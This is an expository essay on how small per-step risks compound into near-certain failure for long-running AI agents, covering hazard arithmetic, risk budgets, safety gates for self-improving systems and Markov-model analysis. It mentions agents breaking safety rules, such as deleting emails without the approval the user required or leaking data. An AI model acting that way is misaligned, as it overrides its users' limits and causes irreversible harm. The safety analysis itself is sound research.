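# How Small Risks Per Step Add Up to Near-Certain Failure in Long-Running Agents

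## Steps, violations and the arithmetic of repeated risk

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts repeatedly. It reads a file, runs a command or sends an email, looks at the result and acts again. It may run for minutes or months, and a company may run thousands of instances at once. Each action carries some chance, typically tiny, of serious and permanent harm, and these chances accumulate. If the chance at every action stays above some fixed positive level, however low, and the agent never stops, the harm eventually happens with probability one.

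The mathematics behind this is much older than AI. Actuaries apply it to human lives, physicists to radioactive atoms, and engineers to machine parts. Agents differ mostly in the number of repetitions. A program that acts once a second acts 31.5 million times in a year.

### Violations, steps and hazards

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get explicit approval before deleting anything. The agent obeys at first. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to carry on with the inbox but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this case to distinguish safety constraints from ordinary task requirements. Missing a task requirement leaves the work unfinished or wrong, which a second try can often fix, but violating a safety constraint may cause irreversible damage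 that good work elsewhere does not make up for.

A *violation* is an irreversible event that breaks a safety requirement. Deleting an email, for example, can be a violation only if nobody kept a backup. One violation makes the whole run unsafe. A *task failure* means only that the agent did not complete a task correctly. Either can happen without the other. Shen and colleagues count "unsafe completions", in which the agent finishes the task but breaks a rule along the way. An agent that refuses to do anything fails every task but commits no violations.

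A *step* is one occasion on which the agent acts and could commit a violation. This definition leaves open how finely to divide the agent's work, so a risk figure means little without its unit. A risk of one in a million per tool call is roughly one in a thousand per task if a task takes a thousand calls. A step also has no length in seconds. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that, in the standard models, each transition takes one discrete time-step and real time does not appear. Converting steps to days therefore requires knowing the rate at which the agent acts.

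The *horizon* is the number of steps for which the agent must stay safe, which may be finite, unknown or infinite. The *survival probability* at step n is the probability that no violation has occurred up to that step. Control theorists use the same quantity. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) defines probabilistic safety as the probability that a system stays inside a safe set for the next H steps, starting from the worst state in a given set of initial states.

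The *hazard* is the probability of a violation at the next step, given everything that has happened so far, with no violation yet. In the inbox case, the hazard is presumably low while the rule is in the user's latest message, and higher once a long conversation separates the rule from the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the hazard given one agent's own history from the average over all histories that reach the same step without an error. An operator who knows only the average cannot tell whether all the agents are careful or a few are about to go wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates hazards of this kind from agents' logs, for episodes of at most 20 steps. The event it measures is the agent's decision to make a claim, which ends the episode.

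### States, actions and policies

In a simple model, an agent can be in one of four states: start, ready, done or failed. From start it always moves to ready, where it can take one of two actions. The safe action finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the agent to start. The risky action finishes the task with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves the agent to failed.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, use this picture to introduce the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and for every action the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities depend on the present state and the action, and the route by which the agent got there makes no difference. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it has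 observed; other authors write strategy, scheduler or adversary. A policy settles every choice, so that only chance still moves the system from state to state, and a system of that sort is a *Markov chain*. (If the policy uses memory, the states of the chain have to include what the agent remembers.)

In the tutorial, a reset action leads from failed back to start, so reaching failed is a task failure. If the reset is removed and failed leads only to itself, reaching it becomes a violation. The probability of a violation then depends on the policy. An agent that always takes the risky action ends in failed half the time. Forejt and colleagues also describe a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.4 on the first visit to ready and the safe action on every later visit. Its chance of a violation is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the agent instead takes the risky action with probability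 0.4 on every visit, the chance rises to about 34%.

An agent that always takes the safe action never reaches failed, and it finishes *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. It could keep returning to start forever, but each attempt has a 30% chance of finishing, so the probability of n returns in a row is 0.7^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A recurring chance of violation leads to failure in the same way. If the agent has an endless queue of tasks, so that done leads back to start, any policy that takes the risky action with at least some fixed positive probability on every visit will reach failed almost surely.

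### A constant hazard

The simplest case is a hazard that has the same value, ε, at every step. The agent survives the first step with probability 1 − ε. Given that it did, it survives the next with probability 1 − ε as well, so it survives both with probability (1 − ε)². After n steps the survival probability is

(1 − ε)^n,

and for any ε above zero this falls towards zero as n grows.

The multiplication requires only that the hazard be ε after every history without a violation. The steps can otherwise depend on one another. Shen and colleagues state a more general result for agents whose outputs, tasks and surroundings may all depend on what happened before. If the hazard never drops below ε, the probability of a violation within n steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

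Let m be the mean number of steps until a violation. The agent always takes at least one step, and with probability 1 − ε that step causes no violation and the expected wait is again m. So m = 1 + (1 − ε)m, which gives m = 1/ε. The half-life is the number of steps after which the survival probability has fallen to one half. Solving (1 − ε)^n = ½ gives n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε)). When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, so the half-life is about 0.693/ε steps.

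An agent with a hazard of one in a million per step that takes one step per second has a half-life of about 693,000 steps, or 8 days. The mean time to a violation is longer, at a million steps or 11.6 days, because a few runs last very long. The probability of a violation is 63% after a million steps and reaches 99% after 4.6 million, about 53 days.

Running 10,000 copies of this agent, each a separate instance of the same model, produces 10,000 steps every second. If the copies fail independently, the probability that none has committed a violation after n seconds is (1 − ε)^(10,000n), and the fleet's half-life is about 69 seconds. Copies of one model may well fail together, which would change this figure.

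| Running time | Violation by then, one copy | Violation by then, 10,000 independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.006% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | 0.06% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | above 99.9999% |
| 1 day | 8% | above 99.9999% |
| 8 days | 50% | above 99.9999% |
| 53 days | 99% | above 99.9999% |

Ord (2025) brought the half-life into the discussion of AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which concerns task failure on software and research tasks. Some of the paper's rules of thumb also apply to violations. Doubling the length of a run squares the survival probability, so the agent with a 50% chance of a clean record after 8 days has a 25% chance after 16 and about 6% after 32. The chance of survival stays at or above 99% for only about one seventieth of the half-life, and each additional nine in the required probability divides that time by ten. For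 the one-in-a-million agent, this means 2.8 hours at 99% and 17 minutes at 99.9%.

Under a constant hazard, the half-life is also the median *remaining* life, counted from any moment. An agent that has run for a month without incident is exactly as likely to commit a violation in the coming week as one started this morning. If ε is unknown, a clean month may provide evidence about its value, but it does not make the agent any safer. It is doubtful that real agents behave this way. Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard for task failure in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the curves in question cannot be used to distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The constant case remains the natural baseline. A falling hazard may or may not fall fast enough to change the outcome.

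### Certain, likely and soon

People often confuse three claims about repeated risk: that a violation is certain in the limit, that it is likely within the planned period, and that it is likely soon. For the single agent in the example, a violation is certain in the limit, likely if the planned period is a month (93%), and unlikely if it is an hour (0.4%). Whether it is likely soon depends on what the operator has time to do about it. For the fleet of 10,000, a violation is likely within minutes.

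With a hazard of one in a trillion, a violation is still certain in the limit, but the half-life rises to about 22,000 years. The chance of a violation over a ten-year deployment is about 0.03%, which many operators would accept. If 10,000 independent copies run at once, however, the half-life for the first violation among them falls to 2.2 years.

Agent data show the same gap between failing eventually and failing soon. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in a simulated office environment. They assigned every moment of a run to one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated), based on the data the agent had accessed, the tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They then estimated a Markov chain from the observed moves between levels. In this chain, a run that enters the violated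 state never leaves it, because "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." The probability of eventually reaching that state is one from every other state.

The eventual probability of a violation is the same for all these tasks, so it cannot help anyone decide which of them to supervise. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore turn to finite horizons. Within five steps, the probability stays below 5% from any state for system administration and code debugging, but for research and communication tasks it is 85% from the mild state and 97% from the elevated one. Their results also provide a check on the constant-hazard formula. With all tasks pooled, an agent in the critical state stays there with probability 93% per step. If nearly all of the remaining 7% leads to a violation, the formula gives 1 − 0.93^5, or 30%, within five steps, and the paper reports 29.5%.

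The prediction that failure eventually becomes certain is less reliable than the five-step figures. The longest run had 25 steps, so figures beyond that are extrapolated from a fitted Markov chain, and a statistical test rejected the chain's assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the certainty to their decision to let an agent's data exposure and tool use only increase in the model. But certainty also requires a nonzero estimated chance of leaving each intermediate level, because otherwise an agent could stay there forever. The coarse labels also record that an agent with sensitive data sent an email but not whether it had removed the sensitive parts, which probably inflates the figures for communication tasks.

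### A guarantee for each step and a guarantee for the run

Engineers often state safety requirements as *chance constraints*, which keep the probability of a violation below a given limit. In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) distinguish three kinds, using the example of a vehicle that must avoid several obstacles during a drive of N steps. An individual constraint limits the chance of breaking one condition at one step. A stage-wise constraint limits the chance of breaking any condition at one step. A mission-wide constraint limits the chance of breaking any condition at any step of the drive. Passengers care about the mission-wide risk, but designers tend to prefer stage-wise constraints because they are much easier to compute with. A risk that is acceptable at each step can then add up to a high risk over the whole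 drive.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so if the risk at each of N steps is at most ε, the risk for the whole run is at most Nε. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) uses this bound to set the safety level for each step. To guarantee a safety level S for the whole run, the designer must require at least 1 − (1 − S)/N at every step. An agent that acts once a second and should have a 99% chance of getting through a year can therefore have a risk of at most one in 3.15 billion per step, which is some 3,000 times stricter than one in a million. For ten thousand copies to have a 99% chance of all getting through the year, the limit would be one in 31.5 trillion.

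Wang and Gros object that the rule is very conservative for long missions because it ignores how violations at different steps overlap. This matters only when the overlap is large. With a constant hazard, the exact requirement for 99% survival is only half a percent looser than the rule. But a limit on the risk at each step does not determine the overlap. Suppose the risk is 1% at each of 100 steps. If the same 1% of runs go wrong at every step, the risk for the whole run is 1%. If a different 1% go wrong each time, it is 100%, and if the steps are independent, it is 63%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) finds that even knowing how violations at each pair of steps are related does not determine the risk of a run with three or more steps. A limit on the hazard avoids this problem because the hazard already takes the history into account.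 If it never exceeds ε, the agent survives N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N.

Controllers that check only the immediate future have the same problem. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that a controller can keep a system inside its safe region with high probability at every moment and still let the risk build up over a long run. Some methods do bound the risk over a whole run. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on automated driving, adds up the failure probabilities of successive blocks of steps and obtains a total that grows at most linearly with time. Such a bound can be adequate for a drive of known length, but it stops being informative if the run is long enough. At a risk of one in a million per step and one step per second,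 the sum reaches 100% on the twelfth day. No fixed limit above zero on the risk per step can protect an endless run, so the limit would have to tighten as the run goes on.

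## How fast the risk per step must fall for lasting safety to be possible

An endless run has a chance of staying safe only if the hazards at all its steps add up to a finite total. A hazard that falls to zero too slowly does not meet this condition. For example, if the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the agent will almost surely commit a violation. If the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, their sum stays below 0.65, and the agent has a 50% chance of never committing a violation.

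### The condition and its proof

Let S_n be the survival probability at step n. Suppose the hazard at step k is at least ε_k after every violation-free history, where ε_1, ε_2, … are fixed numbers. Of the runs that are still clean before step k, a fraction of at least ε_k then go wrong, so

S_k ≤ (1 − ε_k) × S_(k−1).

Every run starts clean, so S_0 = 1, and using the inequality n times gives

S_n ≤ (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) … (1 − ε_n).

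Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), it follows that

S_n ≤ e^−(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n).

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero and a violation has probability 1. By the same inequality, the probability of a violation is at least 99% once the lower bounds add up to 4.6.

Showing that an agent can stay safe forever requires upper bounds on the hazard. Suppose the hazard at step k is at most u_k after every violation-free history, that each u_k is less than one, and that the u_k have a finite sum. Then S_n is at least (1 − u_1)(1 − u_2) … (1 − u_n). Because the sum is finite, there is some step K after which the remaining u_k add up to at most ½. An agent with no violations through step K therefore has at most a 50% chance of ever committing one later. Its chance of reaching that point without a violation is at least (1 − u_1) … (1 − u_K), which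 is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The probability that the agent never commits a violation is therefore at least half of this product.

If the hazard at each step is below one and does not depend on the history, the two halves together show that survival forever has positive probability exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. If the hazard does depend on the history, the best lower bounds may have a finite sum while the best upper bounds have an infinite one, and then neither half applies.

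### Why the steps need not be independent

The two halves resemble the Borel–Cantelli lemmas. By the first lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. By the second, if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (2020) gives both lemmas with explicit rates.

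Neither lemma quite fits the problem of violations. The first doesn't require independence, but it guarantees only that the number of violations is finite, and even one is too many. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that decides which changes a system may make to itself. At one point, the paper describes a system whose error rates have a finite sum as "almost surely safe". The finite sum makes the number of unsafe changes almost surely finite, but it gives only a positive probability that none ever gets through, as the paper's introduction says.

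The second lemma assumes that steps are independent, but an agent's steps are not, and the lemma can fail without that assumption. In the earlier example, where the same 1% of runs go wrong at every step, the per-step probabilities sum to infinity, yet 99% of runs stay clean forever. Summing the hazards gives the correct result. All the bad runs commit their first violation at step one, so the hazard is 1% at that step and zero afterward, for a total of 1%.

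Stepanov (2013), in *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains*, traces this use of conditional probabilities to Paul Lévy in 1937. Lévy's version uses the probability of each event given everything that came before it. Except in a set of histories with probability zero, infinitely many of the events happen exactly when these conditional probabilities sum to infinity. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, and the formal statement is in the Lean community's *Generalized Borel-Cantelli lemma*. Ying and Degenne (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, describe the project behind it, which took about 9,200 lines of code. They illustrate conditioning with a gambler who bets on coin flips. The conditional expectation is the gambler's forecast given the record of past flips, which grows with every flip. For an agent, the record is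 the history so far, and the hazard is the forecast of a violation at the next step.

Lévy's lemma also covers some of the cases in the gap. A run can have only one *first* violation, so the lemma implies that, except with probability zero, a run that stays clean forever has hazards with a finite sum. If the hazards have an infinite sum along every clean history, a violation is therefore almost sure, even when no single step's hazard has a positive lower bound. For example, an agent's hazard might be one in a million while its conversation is long and zero while it is short. The conversation always becomes long again, but at unpredictable times. The hazard may be zero at any given step, so every ε_k is zero and the simple proof fails. The sum of the hazards still grows without bound, so the agent almost surely commits a violation.

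### The result for AI agents

Shen and colleagues prove the first half of the condition for tool-using language-model agents as their Proposition 1. If the hazard at step k is at least ε_k after every violation-free history, and the ε_k have an infinite sum, the agent enters the forbidden region with probability one. Their proof is the one above, and the same inequality gives their finite-horizon lower bound of 1 − (1 − ε)^n for a constant ε. For example, a hazard that never drops below 0.1% gives at least a 63% chance of a violation within 1,000 steps. They count only "safety-critical opportunities" as steps, so a long chat in which the agent does nothing dangerous adds none.

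They then apply the proposition to growing conversations. Suppose that once an agent's history exceeds a certain length, its hazard never drops below some positive ε_0. As long as the history stays above that length, the agent has at least a 1 − (1 − ε_0)^n chance of a violation within the next n opportunities. Whether such an ε_0 exists is an empirical question, but Shen and colleagues suggest a reason why it might. A language model spreads a limited amount of attention over everything in its context, so more text can leave less attention for an old safety rule. They add that the mathematics of attention alone does not prove this, since extra text also changes how the model represents the rule. Attending to a rule is also not the same as obeying it. Their experiments compare short histories with histories of about 6,000 tokens, so they cannot establish a lower bound that holds indefinitely.

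Shen and colleagues also note that the conclusion can fail when the hazards add up to a finite total. If the hazard is ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and keeps halving, it never reaches zero, but the agent has a 29% chance of surviving forever. Resetting the context or restating the rule may also lower the hazard often enough to keep the total finite. They therefore describe the proposition as a sufficient condition for eventual violation and reject the claim that every agent with some randomness must fail.

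### Two hazards that both fall to zero

With a hazard of 1/(k+1) at step k, the agent survives step k with probability k/(k+1). Multiplying these gives

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Survival falls to zero.

With a hazard of 1/(k+1)², the agent survives step k with probability k(k+2)/(k+1)². This product cancels in the same way and leaves

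S_n = ½ × (n+2)/(n+1),

which falls towards one half and never goes below it.

| Steps without a violation | Survival so far, hazard 1/(k+1) | Survival so far, hazard 1/(k+1)² | Chance that a clean agent stays clean forever, hazard 1/(k+1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% | 99.9999% |

For the first agent, the chance of staying clean forever is zero in every row of the table. A longer clean record still improves its chance of surviving any fixed number of further steps, which would not happen under a constant hazard. An agent that has survived n steps has an even chance of surviving another n + 1, so after a clean year it has about an even chance of lasting another year. The mean time to a violation is infinite, even though a violation is certain and half of all runs have one at the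 first step.

Most of the second agent's risk comes early. It has a 25% chance of a violation at step one, but if it gets through the first thousand steps, it has very little chance of a violation after that. An agent can therefore be very dangerous even when its per-step risks add up to a finite total.

An infinite total hazard can be harmless in practice. If the hazard is one in a million at the first step, half of that at the second, a third of that at the third, and so on, the sum is infinite, because multiplying the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... by a constant does not make it converge. But the sum grows so slowly that after 10^100 steps the chance of a violation is only about 0.02%, and the half-life in steps has 301,030 digits. Whether the sum converges determines what happens in the limit, but the risk over any finite horizon depends on how large the sum has become by then.

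The dividing line between hazards with a finite sum and those with an infinite sum is close to 1/k. Hazards proportional to 1/k^p have a finite sum only if p is greater than one. Among hazards that fall slightly faster than 1/k, 1/(k ln k) still has an infinite sum, while 1/(k ln² k) has a finite one. Statisticians often fit falling hazards with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard is proportional to k^(κ−1) with κ > 0. This hazard falls if κ is below one, but always more slowly than 1/k, so extrapolating the curve forever amounts to assuming that failure is certain.

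A hazard can also fall quickly from one product generation to the next and still lead to certain failure, if the number of steps grows at least as fast. Suppose a company halves its agents' hazard per step every year, while its customers double the number of steps the agents take. If the chance of a violation was 1% in the first year, it will be about 1% in every later year, and the chance of having had no violation will halve about every 69 years.

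### Dividing a risk budget among steps

To turn this condition into a design rule, the designer starts with a *risk budget* δ, the total probability of violation allowed over the whole horizon. The designer then chooses limits δ_1, δ_2, … that add up to at most δ and requires the hazard at step k to stay below δ_k. The probability of any violation is then at most δ, however the steps depend on one another.

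If the designer knows the horizon T, the simplest choice is again to give every step an equal share of the risk budget, δ/T. This fails if the run continues past T steps, because the first T steps have already used the whole budget.

When the horizon is unknown, one valid choice is to limit the risk at step k to δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the limits for the first T steps add up to δ × (1 − 1/(T+1)), which stays below δ for every T. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, recommend a shrinking budget of this kind for a system that repeatedly tests and adopts changes to itself. They want to avoid adopting a change that brings no improvement. An operator can often undo such a change, so this error need not be a violation. Their guarantee has the same form. The probability of ever making such an error is at most δ, and the tests need not be independent,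 provided that each is valid given the history before it. They also note that a nonzero error rate per attempt does not imply eventual failure, and give shrinking budgets as the counterexample.

A third method divides the run into blocks of doubling length (step 1, steps 2–3, steps 4–7, and so on). The same formula gives the blocks budgets of δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and each block's budget is divided equally among its steps. The millionth step falls in the twentieth block, which has 524,288 steps and a budget of δ/420.

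For δ = 1%, the limits on the hazard are as follows.

| Step | Known horizon of one million, δ/T | Unknown horizon, δ/(k(k+1)) | Unknown horizon, doubling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000,000,000 | budget exhausted | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At the millionth step, not knowing the horizon makes the limit a million times stricter under the first formula and about 220 times stricter with doubling blocks. The limit is less strict with doubling blocks because they leave almost 5% of the budget for later steps, compared with 0.0001% under the first formula.

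Every schedule has this drawback to some degree. If the limits never increase, the first k are each at least δ_k. Their sum is at most δ, so δ_k is at most δ/k. At the millionth step that is 10⁻⁸, the same as with a known horizon. A schedule can reach this value at one chosen step but not at every step, because the sum of δ/k over all steps is infinite.

Both schedules for an unknown horizon also use half the budget on the first step, which is rarely sensible. A designer can fix this by making the first block longer. If it covers a million steps, the limit per step is 5 × 10⁻⁹ throughout that block, only twice as strict as with a known horizon. The limit then falls to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the next block of two million steps.

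### What a shrinking limit costs

A budget sets a limit on the hazard but does not enforce it. How hard the limit is to meet depends on the method. For the statistical tests of Wu and colleagues, the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_k. With a total budget of 5%, their formula for one standard test implies that the millionth test needs only about four times as much evidence as the first to have a 90% chance of detecting the same improvement. But these tests check whether a change helps on average, and directly verifying that a hazard is below 10⁻¹⁴ is far harder.

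When each test can use only a limited amount of evidence, strict error limits cause more real improvements to be missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that a test with at most 512 observations detects a modest improvement 29% of the time at a fixed error limit of 5%, but under 5% of the time at the limit a shrinking budget sets for the tenth attempt. In their simulations of 40-round runs, a fixed limit of 5% per test led to at least one wrong adoption in 3.4% to 4% of runs, and the shrinking budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. But the shrinking budget also produced somewhat worse final systems in all four settings, and nearly all the wrong adoptions it prevented were changes with no effect. Forty rounds are too few for the difference between a fixed and a shrinking limit to matter much.

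Scrivens studies the same tradeoff over longer horizons. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change based on some measurements of it. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those measurements, a gate that accepts a fraction δ of the unsafe changes can accept at most a fraction C × δ^β of the safe ones, where C and β depend on the overlap and β is below one. Lowering δ therefore also lowers the limit on safe changes. If δ falls like 1/n^p, with p greater than one, its sum over all steps is finite. Under a mild condition on the overlap, the acceptance rates for safe changes then have a finite sum too, so the gate almost surely accepts only finitely many improvements and the system stops getting better.

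The inequality holds for any accept-or-reject test, so a filter on an agent's actions faces the same trade-off. A filter with shrinking limits may stay safe by blocking nearly everything. Scrivens gives an example in which the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. Even under a very generous limit, which lets the error rates over a million proposals add up to one, the best possible test accepts only about 87 out of a million safe changes.

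Schedules in which the risk limit falls more slowly can escape the impossibility result. Scrivens says that with 1/(n ln² n), the gate may go on accepting improvements forever, though more and more rarely. Doubling blocks produce limits that fall at about this rate. Another way to escape the result is to accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, which brings the error rate to zero and removes the need for a budget. Scrivens demonstrates a version of this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by accepting only changes that stay within a certain distance of a model already known to be safe. That distance is based on a sampled estimate of how quickly the model's behaviour can change, with a fivefold safety margin, so the error rate is zero only if the estimate holds.

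### What could make a real hazard fall fast enough

Repairing defects can make the risk per step fall fast enough under favourable conditions. Suppose an agent has hidden defects. When a defect first shows itself, it causes a violation with probability q and otherwise a harmless near miss, after which the developers remove it. Each defect has only one chance to do harm, so it adds at most q to the total risk, however long it stays hidden. With 20 defects and q = 1%, the risk over an endless run is at most 20%. This argument assumes that the number of defects is finite and that the developers notice every near miss. If repairs keep introducing new defects, the sum of the defects' risks can grow without limit.

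A similar requirement applies to agents that learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Its goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the survival probability. The usual standard in learning theory is that the *average* loss per step goes to zero, which is too weak here for the same reason that a hazard falling to zero is. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk, compared with always following the mentor, to go to zero as the horizon grows.

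They first prove that this is impossible in general if the agent asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section is useless in another. The number of sections grows more slowly than the horizon T but faster than the number of questions the agent asks, so the agent must guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong a constant fraction of the time. A wrong guess carries a risk of roughly one divided by the number of sections. That risk shrinks more slowly than 1/T as T grows, so over T steps the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

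Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the standard sense and advice carries over to similar situations. The algorithm follows its current best guess about the mentor and asks for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one number describes each situation, the bound on the extra risk after a million steps is about 1%, and the agent asks for help on about 10% of steps. With ten numbers, these figures rise to about 52% and 72%. Describing a language-model agent's situations would presumably take many more than ten numbers, so the theorem is better evidence that learning can work in principle than that it will work soon.

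The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), stresses that the risk goes to zero as the horizon T grows, not as the current step increases. The algorithm's level of caution depends on T, so it offers no direct guarantee for an endless run. Restarting it in blocks of doubling length should give one, because the bounds for successive blocks shrink almost geometrically and have a finite sum. Even then, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a constant hazard, following the mentor leads to certain failure, so matching the mentor's performance does not provide lasting safety.

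Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, obtain a guarantee for an agent's whole lifetime. Their agent considers many possible models of the world, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. When a mentor seems likely to do better, the agent may defer to the mentor. For a suitable class of events, the designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability 1 − δ, it never causes an event that has not happened before, while the chance that it defers falls to zero. The designers do not have to specify which events worry them. The guarantee requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers, and the calculations are intractable for a rich set of models. The mentor may also cause an event first, after which the guarantee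 no longer covers that event.

Adding checks as the run goes on is a simpler approach. Suppose one proposed action in 100 would be a violation, and each check independently misses one bad action in ten. Twelve checks bring the hazard down to 10⁻¹⁴, the limit at the millionth step under δ/(k(k+1)), and 18 bring it to 10⁻²⁰, the limit at the billionth. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if all the checks miss the same one in 10,000 bad actions, the hazard never falls below one in a million, no matter how many checks the operator adds.

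### What pushes the hazard back up

New situations are the main obstacle to repair and learning, which reduce risk only where the agent or its developers already have experience. Suppose an agent has at least a fixed chance q of a violation whenever it meets a new kind of situation. Its total hazard is then at least q times the number of new kinds it meets. If that number is unlimited, a violation is almost sure, however rare new kinds become. For example, if they arrive at a rate of 1/k at step k, the agent meets about 14 in its first million steps and 21 in its first billion, but the total is still infinite. To survive, the agent must eventually stop meeting new kinds of situation or become steadily better at handling them.

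Drift undermines the evidence behind a budget, because a test that was valid for last year's users, software and tasks may be a poor guide to this year's. Wu and colleagues warn that dividing the budget among time periods does not solve this, because the tests must be justified again in each period.

Attackers are worse than drift because they look for the steps where the agent is weak. They can keep trying, learn from each failed attempt, and wait until the agent's context is long or its supervisor is asleep. The risk per step may therefore rise even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

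Such episodes can make the total hazard infinite even if they are rare. If one step in every thousand has a hazard of at least one in a million, the total grows by at least a billionth per step on average, however safe the other 999 steps are. An agent that acts once a second would then have a half-life of at most 22 years. With 10,000 independent copies running, the first violation among them would occur within about 19 hours in half of all cases.

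## Finite models: reading certain violation from the graph

Adding up hazards requires the probability of a violation after every possible history, which nobody knows for a real agent. But in a model with finitely many states, whether a violation is almost sure depends only on which moves between states are possible, not on how probable they are.

### Bottom components

A Markov chain can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another wherever the probability of that move is above zero. Violations are permanent, so the only arrow from a violating state leads back to itself. A set of states is *strongly connected* if a path of arrows leads from each of its states to every other. A *bottom strongly connected component*, or bottom component for short, is a strongly connected set that no arrow leaves, so a run that enters one stays there forever.

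In a finite chain, every run almost surely ends in a bottom component. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) start their analysis from this fact in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. The proof is short. From any state outside a bottom component, some route leads to a state with no way back. Fewer states are reachable from there, so a route can take only finitely many such steps before it reaches a bottom component.

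Now let n be the number of states and η the smallest probability on any arrow. The shortest route to a bottom component has fewer than n arrows, so the run follows it with probability at least η^n. Wherever a run is, it therefore has at least that chance of being in a bottom component n steps later. The probability that it is still outside after k blocks of n steps is at most

(1 − η^n)^k,

which falls to zero as k grows. This is the constant-hazard formula again, with a block of n steps in place of a single step. The hazard at many individual steps may be zero.

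A violation is therefore almost sure exactly when every bottom component the run can reach is a violating state. Lowering an arrow's probability from 50% to one in a billion does not change the answer, but lowering it to zero may. In the chain that Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted to their office agent, the violated level is the only bottom component, so a violation is certain.

The bound is little help in estimating that waiting time. With ten states and a smallest probability of 1%, η^n is 10⁻²⁰, although the typical wait may be a few dozen steps. The proof relies on a finite n and a positive η. In an infinite state space, a run may never reach a violation, even if one is possible from every state.

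### End components

In a Markov decision process, the agent's policy determines which arrows it uses. A policy that remembers its whole history can produce an infinite chain, so the argument above does not cover all policies. The concept that does is the *end component*. It consists of a non-empty set of states and, for each of these states, a non-empty set of permitted actions, with two properties:

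- A permitted action never leads outside the set, whatever the outcome of chance.
- Using only permitted actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

An agent can stay in an end component forever by keeping to the permitted actions. Unlike a bottom component, an end component may have exits, which the agent takes only if its policy chooses some other action.

The computer scientist Luca de Alfaro proved the main result about end components in 1997, and *Revelations* (2024) restates it in two parts. Under any policy, the states that the agent visits infinitely often, together with the actions it takes there infinitely often, almost surely form an end component. Conversely, for every end component, some policy started inside it almost surely visits all its states and takes all its permitted actions infinitely often.

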